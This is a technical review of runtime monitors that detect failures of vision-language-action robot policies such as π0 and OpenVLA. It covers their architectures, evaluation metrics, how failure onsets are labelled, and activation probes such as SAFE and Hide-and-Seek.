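# Runtime monitoring of vision-language-action robot policies: the available signals and how they are validated

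## How these robot policies act and what a monitor can observe

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate". Developers start with a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations until it reproduces the demonstrated movements. One such network can attempt many tasks, including some its training never covered, but it often fails. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting these failures, put success rates at up to 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones, for models published in 2023 and 2024.

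A VLA outputs movement targets in the same format whether the gripper is holding the cup or has missed it, and it has no output that signals failure. A runtime monitor is a separate procedure that follows a rollout (one attempt at one task, ending at success, a stop or the time limit) and raises an alarm when the attempt seems to be failing.

### One inference cycle

*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy with 3.3 billion parameters. Its input consists of two or three colour images, the instruction and the robot's current joint angles. Encoders turn these into vectors of a common format, which then pass through the 18 layers of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. Each layer adds an update to each vector, which *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) writes as $z^{i+1} = z^i + f^i(z^i)$. The vectors between the layers are the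 network's activations, also called features or hidden states. The network computes them at every query anyway, so a monitor that reads them adds very little computation.

A smaller set of weights, the action expert, then produces an action chunk, $A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$. For π0, the length $H$ is 50 actions. Arms that take 20 commands a second execute only the first 16 actions, and robots that take 50 commands a second execute only the first 25. The robot discards the rest, and the policy produces a new chunk from fresh images. Successive chunks overlap, so a monitor can check whether their predictions agree. On the slower arms, the next chunk covers the same moments as the last 34 of the 50 predicted actions.

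One query takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card (an RTX 4090), but the robot waits 0.5 to 0.8 seconds between queries, and no new image affects its motion in that interval. If the cup slips just after a query, any monitor that depends on the network's internals or outputs can't detect the slip until the next query, while a monitor on the camera stream could in principle react at once.

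Other VLAs vary this pattern. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open 7-billion-parameter model that takes one image and the instruction, without joint angles or earlier images, and outputs a single action per query, about six times a second. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to π0 that first turns a broad command, such as cleaning a bedroom, into a subtask in words ("pick up the pillow"), then generates the chunk from the subtask and the images. Simple feedback controllers move the joints towards the targets without trajectory planning or collision detection, so no later software in that system would catch a bad chunk.

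### Action tokens and flow matching

OpenVLA outputs robot actions as tokens, the way a language model outputs text. Each action has seven numbers: three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The developers divided the usual range of each number into 256 bins and assigned each bin a rarely used token from the model's vocabulary. The network emits seven tokens in sequence, each from an explicit probability distribution over the bins. Because the policy already computes this distribution, a monitor can use it to calculate how probable the emitted token was or how flat the distribution is. Each token position always corresponds to the same number in the action, as *SCALE* (2026) explains, so a flat distribution at the seventh token concerns only the gripper.

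Binning works badly on robots that receive many commands per second. For a two-armed robot at 50 commands a second, one second of movement takes 700 tokens, most of them almost equal to the one before, so a network can reach a low training error by copying the last token. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) compresses the chunk first. A discrete cosine transform rewrites each movement curve as a sum of waves, rounding removes the small coefficients, and byte-pair encoding merges frequent combinations into single tokens, which reduces the 700 tokens to 53. π0-FAST is the version of π0 that outputs these tokens. They still have probabilities, but each one describes part of the shape of the whole chunk, so a monitor can no longer assign the uncertainty of one token to one joint at one moment. The number of tokens also changes from query to query. Newer tokenizers, which *ActionPiece*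 (2026) reviews, learn the code itself from action data.

π0 and π0.5 generate their actions by flow matching, which involves no action tokens at run time. The procedure starts from a chunk filled with random noise $A^0$. The network outputs a direction $v_\theta$ in which to shift all the numbers, and ten small steps lead from noise to a usable chunk:

$$A^{\tau+\delta} = A^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o_t), \qquad \delta = 0.1$$

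Here $o_t$ is the observation, and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished actions). The network learns these directions in training from demonstrated chunks mixed with noise in varying proportions.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that the likelihood of a finished chunk is unknown for policies of this type, so a monitor that needs a measure of uncertainty has to estimate one. They do this by generating a batch of chunks from the same observation and comparing them. In measurements reported in *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one slowed π0 by a factor of 1.52 and π0-FAST by a factor of 2.21.

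| Policy | Output of one query | Token probabilities | Overlap between successive chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | one action, as seven tokens | yes | no |
| π0-FAST | a chunk, as a varying number of tokens | yes | yes |
| π0 | a continuous chunk | no | yes |
| π0.5 | a subtask in words, then a continuous chunk | for the words only | yes |

The decoder also determines which activations exist. The last layer yields one vector per emitted token in a token policy, and one per action per flow step in π0. With π0's default settings, that makes 500 vectors, and the monitor's designer has to decide how to pool them.

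Flow matching's main advantage at run time is speed. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds per chunk for π0-FAST and 100 for π0. *FASTer* (2025) found a smaller gap in simulated tasks on a newer GPU, where π0-FAST took 197–556 milliseconds and π0 took 176. Tokens are better for training, however, and π0.5 uses both methods. Its developers train it first on FAST tokens and then add the flow-matching expert.

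### What a monitor can read

A monitor maps everything recorded up to time $t$ to a numerical score $s_t$, which should be higher the more the rollout looks like a failure. The monitor raises an alarm the first time $s_t$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. Some monitors let the threshold vary during the rollout. Römer and colleagues and *SAFE* both set the threshold from scores on held-out successful rollouts, a procedure called conformal calibration.

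Monitors differ in the access they need. Those that use only the camera images work with any policy, including closed ones. Reading activations requires running the policy oneself or having an interface that exposes its internals. Monitors that use the output actions need access to those actions, and often permission to query the policy several times on the same input. The remaining option is a separate model, such as a vision-language model that watches the video and judges the robot's progress on the task.

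Bhardwaj and colleagues timed examples of all four kinds of monitor on one graphics card. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) took 0.026 milliseconds, and small neural networks on the same activations took 0.12 to 0.18. Two monitors of the output actions took 0.4 and 1.1 milliseconds, and two monitors of the camera input took 0.25 and 7.3. Robometer, an outside model with 4 billion parameters, took 550 milliseconds, which is about the time between queries to π0 on a fast robot. A monitor that slow can still be useful, but its output arrives about one chunk late.

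Some monitors are hard to assign to a single access level. Bhardwaj and colleagues class one component of Römer's monitor as camera-based, although its original form uses the output of the policy's own image encoder, which a monitor without access to the policy's internals could not read. *ReAP* (2026) instead groups monitors by method, into those based on action uncertainty, external foundation models, several combined signals, or predictions of future states under the proposed actions. Monitors in the last group span access levels because they combine the robot's current observations with the policy's proposed actions.

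### From single-task to generalist policies

Runtime monitoring of learned robot policies began with policies that imitate demonstrations of one task. Small errors by these policies lead the robot into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where the errors grow. For a single task, developers can record successful runs and flag any departure from them as a possible failure, or they can also collect failed runs and train a classifier on both. According to *SAFE*, most earlier detectors were trained and tested on the same single task.

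Both approaches are harder to apply to a generalist policy. A new instruction or a new kitchen differs from the recorded runs but is not itself a failure, and nobody can collect failures in advance for every task a user might request. Some detectors worked without training for each task, but they needed a lot of computation. One drew 256 action samples at each query, and others used a large vision-language model. *SAFE* therefore posed a multitask version of the problem, in which the detector learns from some tasks and is tested on others. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same setup and test all twenty ways of splitting six tasks into three for training and three for testing.

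Five test settings recur in this work.

- LIBERO is a family of simulated manipulation tasks. Its hardest suite, LIBERO-10, has ten long tasks, on which OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of the rollouts in *SAFE*, π0-FAST in 60.2% and π0 in 85.2%.
- *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) builds on LIBERO to test how robust VLAs are.
- SimplerEnv rebuilds the scenes of real demonstration data in simulation, so that a policy trained on physical robots can run there without further training.
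- VLABench is a simulated benchmark of instructions that call for reasoning over many steps.
- DROID is a large collection of real demonstrations with a Franka arm on a movable desk, and laboratories copy its arm and cameras to run policies trained on it.

### Measuring detection

Suppose a monitor has followed ten rollouts with a time limit of 100 steps. The scores are invented, and the threshold is 0.55.

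| Rollout | Outcome | Highest score | Step of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failure | 0.90 | 40 |
| B | failure | 0.80 | 60 |
| C | failure | 0.60 | 80 |
| D | failure | 0.30 | none |
| E | success | 0.70 | 50 |
| F | success | 0.50 | none |
| G | success | 0.40 | none |
| H | success | 0.25 | none |
| I | success | 0.20 | none |
| J | success | 0.10 | none |

The true-positive rate is the share of failures that set off the alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm at any time, here one of six, or 17%. Even a brief spike counts as an alarm, so the table lists only each rollout's highest score.

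Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a monitor catches and the share of successes it does not flag, which here is (75% + 83%) / 2 = 79%. Plain accuracy would be 80%, but when failures are rare, a monitor can score well on it by rarely raising an alarm. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a plain accuracy of 60% in this sample, and 95% if only one rollout in twenty failed. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% in both cases.

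All of these numbers depend on the threshold. At 0.28 the monitor catches all four failures, but it also interrupts three of the six successes, and balanced accuracy falls to 75%. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. A and B each outscore all six successes, C outscores five and D outscores three, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues also compute AUROC over single moments, which requires someone to first mark the failure onset, the time at which each failed rollout starts to go wrong.

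A monitor can have a high AUROC and still raise alarms too late to help, so most papers also report the detection time, which is the fraction of the rollout that has passed when the alarm goes off, averaged over failures. Definitions differ in how they treat missed failures. *SAFE* counts a missed failure as 1, as if the alarm had come at the very end, which gives (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1) / 4 = 0.70 in the example. The formal definition in *Progress Probes P²* averages only over the failures the monitor caught, which gives 0.60 for the same ten rollouts. Under that definition, a monitor can look fast by catching a few early, obvious failures and missing the rest, so the detection time means little without the true-positive rate.

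## What counts as a failure and when it begins

The table of ten rollouts above listed which ones had failed. In a real test, someone has to decide which rollouts failed, and any claim about early warning also requires deciding when each failure began. Researchers differ in how they make both decisions, so similar scores can mean different things.

### Four meanings of failure

"Failure" can mean that a rollout ended without completing its task, that the robot behaved erratically, or that it moved smoothly but made no progress. Many monitors also treat a situation unlike the training data as a failure warning in itself.

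Most studies score a monitor against task completion. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, count a rollout as failed if it hasn't met a fixed success condition by the time limit. In one of their simulated tasks, two arms must cover more than 75% of a box with a cloth within 64 steps, or about 13 seconds, so near misses and late completions both count as failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the limit at 35 queries to the policy and also counts any rollout that ends early for safety reasons as a failure.

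Agia and colleagues divide failures by behaviour. Their system, Sentinel, monitors diffusion policies, which generate action chunks from noise much as π0 does. In this work, each policy learns only one task. In an erratic failure, successive plans conflict, for example when the policy alternates between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right. The robot may hit something, so Sentinel has to raise the alarm quickly. In a task-progression failure, the plans are consistent but don't solve the task, and the robot stalls, drifts away or puts the object in the wrong place. The cloth policy usually failed this way, by letting go of the cloth before reaching the box. Sentinel has a separate detector for each category.

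The second category is defined as everything outside the first, so the pair should be exhaustive, but the authors concede that it may not be. Repeated grasping, for example, is hard to classify. *FailureSpot* (2026) lists it among the recurring failures of VLAs and reports that the robot's successive action chunks are very similar as it retries the same grasp. An observer might call this erratic, but a measure of disagreement between plans would be low. One rollout can also include several kinds of failure. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) show OpenVLA grasping the wrong object, dropping it and then stalling. *Spa-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on physical robots, assigns each failed rollout the one mode out of nine that seems most directly responsible and records the other problems as secondary notes.

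### Why novelty is not failure

Agia and colleagues also tested a policy that closes the lids of a box with two simulated arms. When the box's proportions went beyond those in the demonstrations, the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts, but three monitors that measured how far the current observation lay from earlier successful runs raised an alarm on every one of these successes. With familiar boxes, where the policy succeeded 91% of the time, one of these monitors caught only a quarter of the failures, while the other two caught them all.

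Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLA-FAIL* that a policy can generate inconsistent actions even in a familiar scene with no visible anomaly. They expect their own monitor, which combines a novelty score with a consistency score, to miss cases where the policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

Novelty and failure sometimes coincide. In a test with an unfamiliar black cup (30 successful and 20 failed rollouts on a physical robot), a novelty score beat the method proposed in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. The paper suggests this happened because the test had only one task. That explanation seems plausible, and it gives reason not to expect the same result from a generalist policy.

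### Outcome labels and onset labels

The easiest label to collect is a single bit per rollout, success or failure. A detector that scores every step needs a training target for every step, and *ValueFormer* (2026) explains that if the bit is copied to all of them, the detector learns to treat the clean approach before a botched grasp as a sign of failure. Park and colleagues found that copying gave balanced accuracy about 19 percentage points lower, on both OpenVLA and π0, than a method that searches each failed rollout for the steps most indicative of failure. As a compromise, *ReAP* uses a target of $t/(T-1)$ at step $t$ of a failed rollout with $T$ steps, which rises from 0 to 1. This doesn't require knowing when the failure began, but the target is 0.5 halfway through the rollout whether or not the failure has begun by then.

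Other studies ask people to mark the onset. Annotators for *SAFE* watched videos of failed rollouts and marked when they would have taken over to prevent the failure. This moment is clear when the robot breaks an object. It is harder to place when the robot freezes, because it may still resume, or when it misses several grasps in a row, because there is no obvious turning point. The annotators put the onset a few seconds into a freeze or after a few retries. When a rollout looked fine but ran out of time, they put the onset at the very end.

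*FailPoint-X* (2026) replaces the single moment with an interval, usually 10 to 40 video frames long. A flag marks robots that are stuck or circling, and in those cases the annotator places the interval near the start of a period of at least two seconds without progress. The annotator can also answer "uncertain". One person made all 756 records, so nobody knows how much a second person's intervals would have differed. Seligmann and colleagues don't use onsets, and call the choice of a point of failure "fundamentally arbitrary" when a policy may retry.

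A simulator can log exact, repeatable times for events such as the first grasp attempt or a dropped object, and *RESCUE* (2026) uses both as reference points. But a stall produces no such event, and a firm grasp of the wrong object looks like a success in a log that records only grasps.

### Onsets marked by a language model

Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that accepts images and text, to mark when each failure began. It received the instruction and the whole recorded video, which makes the task easier than live monitoring. The prompt defined the onset as the earliest frame at which an irreversible mistake appears, or at which the behaviour becomes clearly unrecoverable and the robot isn't correcting it. The model had to return one frame number, a confidence, one or two pieces of visual evidence and a failure type, such as a drop, a collision or a wrong object. If no decisive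 change was visible, it still had to pick the earliest frame where the signs of failure were clearest and report low confidence. The researchers used these onsets to analyse timing and training, but not in their main accuracy results.

To check the onsets, four machine learning researchers each rated the same 76 failed rollouts. They agreed with GPT-5.2 in 90.7% of the 304 ratings. All four agreed with it on 75% of the rollouts, and at least one agreed on every rollout. However, the raters watched videos whose border turned from green to red at the model's onset, and they were instructed to accept small offsets. The study therefore shows that people find the model's choice acceptable, but not that they would have picked the same moment unprompted. It also doesn't estimate the typical error in seconds, which matters a lot for a claim that alarms come slightly before the onset.

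Other prompts specify a different moment. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses a Qwen model to mark, for each object, the earliest time at which a manipulation fails. The prompt in *FailPatch* (2026) specifies the earliest visible mistake or wrong commitment, and explicitly excludes the moment when failure is already irreversible.

An invented rollout shows how much the definitions can differ. A robot has 30 seconds to put a cup on a shelf. At 4 seconds it grips the cup visibly too close to the rim, and at 9 seconds the cup slips out and lands on the table. The robot tries to pick it up again and misses three times, the last at 16 seconds. At 18 seconds it knocks the cup onto the floor, out of reach. The monitor raises its alarm at 12 seconds.

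| Definition of the onset | Onset | Timing of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest visible mistake | 4 s | 8 s late |
| First failed manipulation | 9 s | 3 s late |
| Moment a person would take over, after a few retries | 16 s | 4 s early |
| Irreversible mistake | 18 s | 6 s early |
| No onset, only the time limit | 30 s | 18 s early |

### The last moment to save the attempt

Whether a mistake is irreversible is a question about what would have happened next, and a video contains only what did happen. In a simulator, researchers can go back and try. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) restores saved states from failed OpenVLA rollouts and lets the policy continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. The estimated chance of success from the state at step $t$ is the share of continuations that succeed:

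$$\hat{R}_t = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b=1}^{4} \mathbb{1}[\text{continuation } b \text{ succeeds}]$$

The point of no return is the earliest tested state after which $\hat{R}$ stays at or below 0.1. With four continuations, this means all four must fail. The estimate is rough, since a policy that would still succeed one time in four has a 32% chance of failing four times in a row ($0.75^4$). Requiring $\hat{R}$ to stay low at all later tested states makes such errors less likely.

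This procedure tests only the policy acting alone. A person or a recovery routine might still save the attempt later. The recoverability horizon is the latest moment at which some available intervention would still succeed often enough, so it depends on which interventions exist. It can also fall at a moment when nothing striking happens on camera. Among 14 failures in one experiment in *RESCUE*, the median horizon came 7 steps after the first grasp attempt and 34 steps before the robot dropped the object, counting only failures in which those events occurred. An annotator who marked the drop as the onset of failure would have placed it well after the horizon.

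### Hard cases

A robot that needs 29 seconds to finish a task succeeds under a 30-second limit but fails under a 28-second limit. An alarm at 25 seconds is therefore a false alarm under the longer limit and a correct detection under the shorter one, even though the robot's movements are the same.

A robot may also complete the task but do damage on the way. For example, it might put a bowl of beans on a plate but spill half the beans. If the success condition checks only the bowl's position, this counts as a success, and a monitor that reacts to the spill is marked as raising a false alarm. Agia and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a policy closes a box but damages its lids. They removed successes with unacceptable behaviour from the data used to set the alarm threshold, because the monitor would otherwise treat such behaviour as normal. Their test labels still depend on task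 completion alone. *FailPatch* has a stricter category, "reliable success", which excludes rollouts with a visible collision, failed grasp, wrong object, long stall or retry.

Now suppose the robot carries the bowl exactly as it does in successful rollouts, but the beans happen to lie unevenly and slide off. A camera-based monitor could detect the spill once it happens. If nothing observable distinguished this rollout from successful ones before the spill, no monitor could have predicted it, and a study should not require an advance warning.

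When a policy confidently grasps the wrong object, its motion is smooth and the scene can be familiar, so neither erratic motion nor novelty reveals the failure. This fits Sentinel's category of task-progression failures. Its onset is especially uncertain because the mistake may be visible as soon as the arm heads for the wrong object, but it becomes irreversible only when the robot can no longer put the object back.

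The last case is a policy that drops the cup, picks it up and finishes. The outcome is a success, so an alarm at the drop counts as a false alarm even though the drop was real. Annotators for *SAFE* marked only failed rollouts, so those labels can't be used to tell such an alarm from a groundless one. How much this matters depends on how often policies recover. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) reports recovery rates of 3% for SmolVLA, 6% for ACT and 21% for Wall-X. *ValueFormer* avoids the problem by labelling intervals that contain mistakes, including those the policy recovers from. The intervals require no extra annotation where a remote-control station already records each human intervention. With this supervision, average precision on held-out data rose from 0.38 to 0.82. Average precision measures how well the scores rank mistakes above normal moments, and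 its maximum is 1.

### Detection, early detection and prediction

A study that has only outcome labels can show that its monitor separates failed rollouts from successful ones and raises alarms before the time limit. Seligmann and colleagues measure timing as the time saved compared with waiting for the limit. This is useful to an operator who would otherwise wait, but the alarm may still come long after the failure itself, such as a dropped cup. Agia and colleagues explicitly describe Sentinel as detecting failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

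Onset labels support a claim of early detection. Across four settings, the monitor from Park and colleagues raised its alarms, on average, 2% to 8% of the rollout's length before the onsets marked by GPT-5.2. One version of the detector from *SAFE* was late on average in three of the four, by as much as 27%. These averages include only the failures that each monitor caught. Because GPT-5.2 was prompted to mark an irreversible mistake, an alarm slightly before the onset can still follow the first visible error, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor predicts failures, though it is good evidence that it detects them in time.

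To show that a monitor predicts failures, a study has to restrict it to evidence from before the failure. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* cuts each failed rollout at the last tested state from which the policy could still recover, then compares the scores with those of successful rollouts at the same elapsed time. *ReAP* is designed to predict failures, since one of its two components scores proposed actions before the robot executes them. But its evaluation can't establish that the alarms precede the mistakes, because it has no onset labels. With OpenVLA, the average detection time was 33% of the way through the rollout, and some mistakes may already have happened by then.

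The earliest alarms are better read as forecasts that an attempt is likely to fail. For π0-FAST on LIBERO, *SAFE* reports that its detector flagged 40% of the failures after the first timestep. The robot had barely moved, so the detector can't have recognised a botched grasp. It had little information except the starting scene, the instruction and the policy's first response to them. An operator could use such an alarm to decline the task, but it doesn't indicate when the robot will go wrong.

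## Probes trained on the policy's internal activations

A probe is a small network trained to estimate one quantity from a policy's activations while the policy's own weights stay fixed. The detector that flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after one timestep is a probe that predicts whether the rollout will fail. Other probes use the same activations to estimate the robot's progress on the task.

### Building a probe

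*SAFE* runs the policy on several tasks, stores its activations at every query and labels each rollout as a success or a failure. It then trains a small network, the probe, to predict the label from the activations. At run time, the probe takes the activations from each new query and outputs a score.

The researchers pool the last layer's vectors from each query into a single vector $e_t$. They try the first vector, the last, the average, and the first and last joined, and keep whichever works best on held-out rollouts of the training tasks. The training sets are small. LIBERO-10 supplied 50 rollouts for each of ten tasks, and the probe trained on 210 of these, 60% of the rollouts from seven tasks. Training usually takes less than a minute.

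One version of the probe uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network $g$ with two layers. It scores each step separately, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid function $\sigma$, and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

The score lies between 0 and $t$ and can never fall, even if the robot recovers. It also grows with elapsed time, which complicates its evaluation. With $y_i = 1$ for a failed rollout and 0 for a successful one, the training loss is

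$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1 - y_i) \sum_t s_t \Big]$$

Minimising it pushes the score towards its maximum $t$ in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones.

The other version uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. Its score $s_t = \sigma(\text{LSTM}(e_1, \dots, e_t))$ stays between 0 and 1 and can fall again. It trains with cross-entropy at every step:

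$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1 - y_i) \log(1 - s_t) \big]$$

A simpler alternative needs no trained network. It stores all activations from successful rollouts in one set, $E_{\text{succ}}$, and those from failed rollouts in another, $E_{\text{fail}}$. It then scores a new vector $e_t$ by how much closer it is to the failures than to the successes: $s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}})$. The distance $d$ can be, for example, the average cosine distance to the nearest stored vectors. Such feature-distance methods serve as baselines for measuring how much the trained network adds.

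### The shared failure zone

The idea for the probe came from a plot of π0-FAST's activations on LIBERO-10, made with t-SNE, an algorithm that places high-dimensional vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Regardless of the task, points from failing rollouts gathered in one region, which *SAFE* calls the "failure zone". In one example, the points stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

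t-SNE received no outcome labels, so it can't have produced the separation by fitting them. But it preserves neighbourhoods and distorts larger distances, so the width of a gap between two groups means little. The plot also doesn't show what the points in a group have in common. π0-FAST failed on LIBERO mainly by producing unstable actions that moved the arm into odd poses and out of the camera's view. Images without the arm look similar across many tasks, so the failure zone may partly reflect that similarity rather than an abstract representation of failure.

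A probe can be useful even when failures don't form a single visible zone in the plot. OpenVLA usually failed by freezing or shaking in place, and its failures formed small clusters scattered across the plot. A probe still separated these failures from successes on new tasks, presumably using directions in the activations that a two-dimensional plot doesn't show.

### Simulation results on seen and unseen tasks

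The researchers tested the probe on three policies in LIBERO-10, with three of the ten tasks held out, and on a reproduction of π0 in SimplerEnv, with one of four tasks held out for each of two robots. LIBERO ends a successful rollout as soon as the task is complete, while failures run to the time limit. To remove this difference in length, the researchers cut all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing AUROC. The table gives results on the held-out tasks, averaged over three random choices of those tasks.

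| Policy and benchmark | MLP probe | LSTM probe | Cosine distance to nearest neighbours | Best method without a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 (cosine distance) |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 (disagreement between successive chunks) |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.75 (variance of sampled gripper commands) |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 (a learned model of the activations) |
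| Average | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | |

With π0-FAST and π0, the best methods outperformed the probes, but they drew ten action samples at each query, which slows the policy. With π0-FAST, the cosine distance did about as well as these methods without extra samples.

On average, the MLP beat the cosine distance by 0.04, but most of that gap comes from SimplerEnv. Across the three LIBERO policies, the gap is about 0.01. On tasks from the training set, the cosine distance and the MLP both averaged 0.81 and the LSTM averaged 0.82, so a trained network seems to help mainly on new tasks. Three random splits are weak evidence for the size of that benefit, because the results vary a lot with the choice of held-out tasks. For the MLP on π0, the standard deviation is 0.12.

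### Finding the informative steps

Both versions of the probe are trained with every step of a failed rollout labeled as a failure, including the normal steps. The MLP's loss makes this problem worse because it gives the most weight to the earliest steps, which are the most likely to be normal. The output at step $\tau$ enters the score at that step and at every later one, so it counts $T - \tau + 1$ times in a rollout of $T$ steps.

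Park and colleagues illustrated the problem with t-SNE plots of OpenVLA and π0. They first coloured all steps of failed rollouts as failures, and the success and failure colours overlapped heavily. Recolouring the steps before the onset of failure as successes separated the colours much more clearly, so many early steps of failed rollouts must lie among the steps of successful ones.

Their method, Hide-and-Seek, trains an LSTM from outcome labels alone but doesn't copy the label to every step. It compares a failed rollout $f$ with a successful rollout $s$ using only the highest score in each:

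$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\big(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{f} + \max_t s_t^{s}\big)$$

If the score peaks at 0.7 in the failed rollout and 0.4 in the successful one, a margin $m_r$ of 1 gives a loss of 0.7. Training raises the failed rollout's peak and lowers the successful one's. Only one step in the failed rollout needs a high score, so a normal approach before a failed grasp can keep a low score.

For failed rollouts, a second loss uses the step where the score rises most sharply as an estimate of when the failure begins, and pushes the average score after that step above the average before it. This estimate is poor in an untrained network, so the researchers add the second loss only after 50 rounds of training with the peak comparison alone.

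On LIBERO-10, the peak comparison alone gave a balanced accuracy of 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.86 for π0. The second loss alone gave about 0.6, and using both gave 0.84 and 0.89. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the peak comparison, which lets the network select which step to treat as the failure.

On held-out tasks, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.83 for OpenVLA and 0.89 for π0, while the MLP from *SAFE* scored 0.78 and 0.80. Hide-and-Seek's lead over other methods was smaller on VLABench, where π0.5 attempted more varied tasks. It scored 0.71 on the held-out tasks there, and the cosine-distance method scored 0.70.

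The timing of the steps it finds also looks plausible. With OpenVLA, the sharpest rise came on average 42% of the way through failed rollouts, and the onset marked by GPT-5.2 came at 40%. With π0, the figures were 47% and 48%. But these averages could match even if many individual rollouts did not. Any step that distinguishes failures from successes would also satisfy the training objective, even if it reveals a difficult starting layout rather than a mistake.

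### Training on the steps before a failure

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat early steps in nearly the opposite way. To get alarms before the failure, they label every step up to its onset as a failure and leave all later steps out of training. They reason that training on activations recorded after a failure helps a probe recognise attempts that have already failed, but not those that are about to fail.

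The VLA-TuG probe averages the activations for each camera and for the instruction, and feeds the three averages to an LSTM. The researchers tested it on π0.5 and on GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. Gemini, Google's language model, labeled the onset of each failure from video as the earliest moment when the mistake that caused it became apparent. If there was no such moment, Gemini labeled the point when a person would take over.

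The main measure counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes at or before its onset. The researchers plot the share of failures caught against the false-alarm rate, up to a rate of 40%, and report the area under the curve as a percentage of the maximum. A monitor that caught failures no more often than it flagged successes would score at most 20%. The table compares four ways of labelling failed rollouts, using GR00T on LIBERO-X, a larger extension of LIBERO. All results are for tasks outside the training set.

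| Steps labelled as failure | New tasks | New combinations of familiar elements | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the onset, later steps left out | 40 | 47 | 39 |
| Last 2.4 seconds before the onset, later steps left out | 40 | 37 | 26 |
| Every step of the rollout | 38 | 31 | 22 |
| From 2.4 seconds before the onset to the end | 31 | 25 | 17 |

Labelling the steps up to the onset helped most when the test tasks differed most from the training tasks. The evidence from LIBERO-10 is weaker. With π0.5, labelling every step scored 52 on held-out tasks and the researchers' own scheme scored 48, but this difference is well within the variation between splits. VLA-TuG did better than the other methods in three of the five simulated settings with unseen tasks. Its clearest lead was on new skills, where it scored 39 and the LSTM from *SAFE* scored 30.

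These results don't directly contradict Hide-and-Seek, because the two studies score alarms differently. Park and colleagues count an alarm at any time during a failed rollout as correct, so a probe can score well by recognising the failure itself. Podolinsky and colleagues give no credit for that. The steps before a failure's onset may look mostly normal but still contain a weak signal that a probe trained specifically on those steps could detect.

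### Predicting the type of failure

VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure. Gemini sorted each failure into one of ten types, such as acting on the wrong object, failing to grasp, placing an object badly or getting stuck. Acting on the wrong object was the most common type on LIBERO-X, accounting for 37% of failures. Podolinsky and colleagues merged the rarest types, leaving seven, and averaged accuracy over types so that common ones would not dominate. By this measure, always guessing the most common type scores 14%.

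At its first alarm, the probe identified the correct failure type in 34–36% of cases on familiar tasks and 20–26% on unseen ones. The correct type was among its top three predictions in 56–60% of cases on unseen tasks. The paper's headline improvement of up to 44% over the baseline is relative, with top-three accuracy rising from 39% to 56% on new skills. These figures cover only failures that set off an alarm, and they measure agreement with Gemini's labels.

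Predicting the failure type at the onset marked by Gemini, instead of at the first alarm, raised accuracy on unseen tasks to 30–31%. A real monitor wouldn't have that onset time, but the result suggests that bad timing explains only part of the error. With accuracy this low, a response that depends on the exact type, such as repeating a grasp, would often be wrong. The researchers suggest choosing the response that suits the riskiest of the three leading guesses, which requires a less precise prediction.

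### Sparse features with names

A probe's score doesn't indicate what went wrong, because an individual number in an activation vector rarely has a clear meaning. A network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number mixes several of them. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, separate the mixture with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $u_i$:

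$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\, u_i$$

Training keeps $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ but penalises a large sum of the weights $\alpha_i$, so most of them are zero for any given vector. In OpenVLA, about 50 of 16,384 features were active at a time. Training uses no information about tasks or outcomes.

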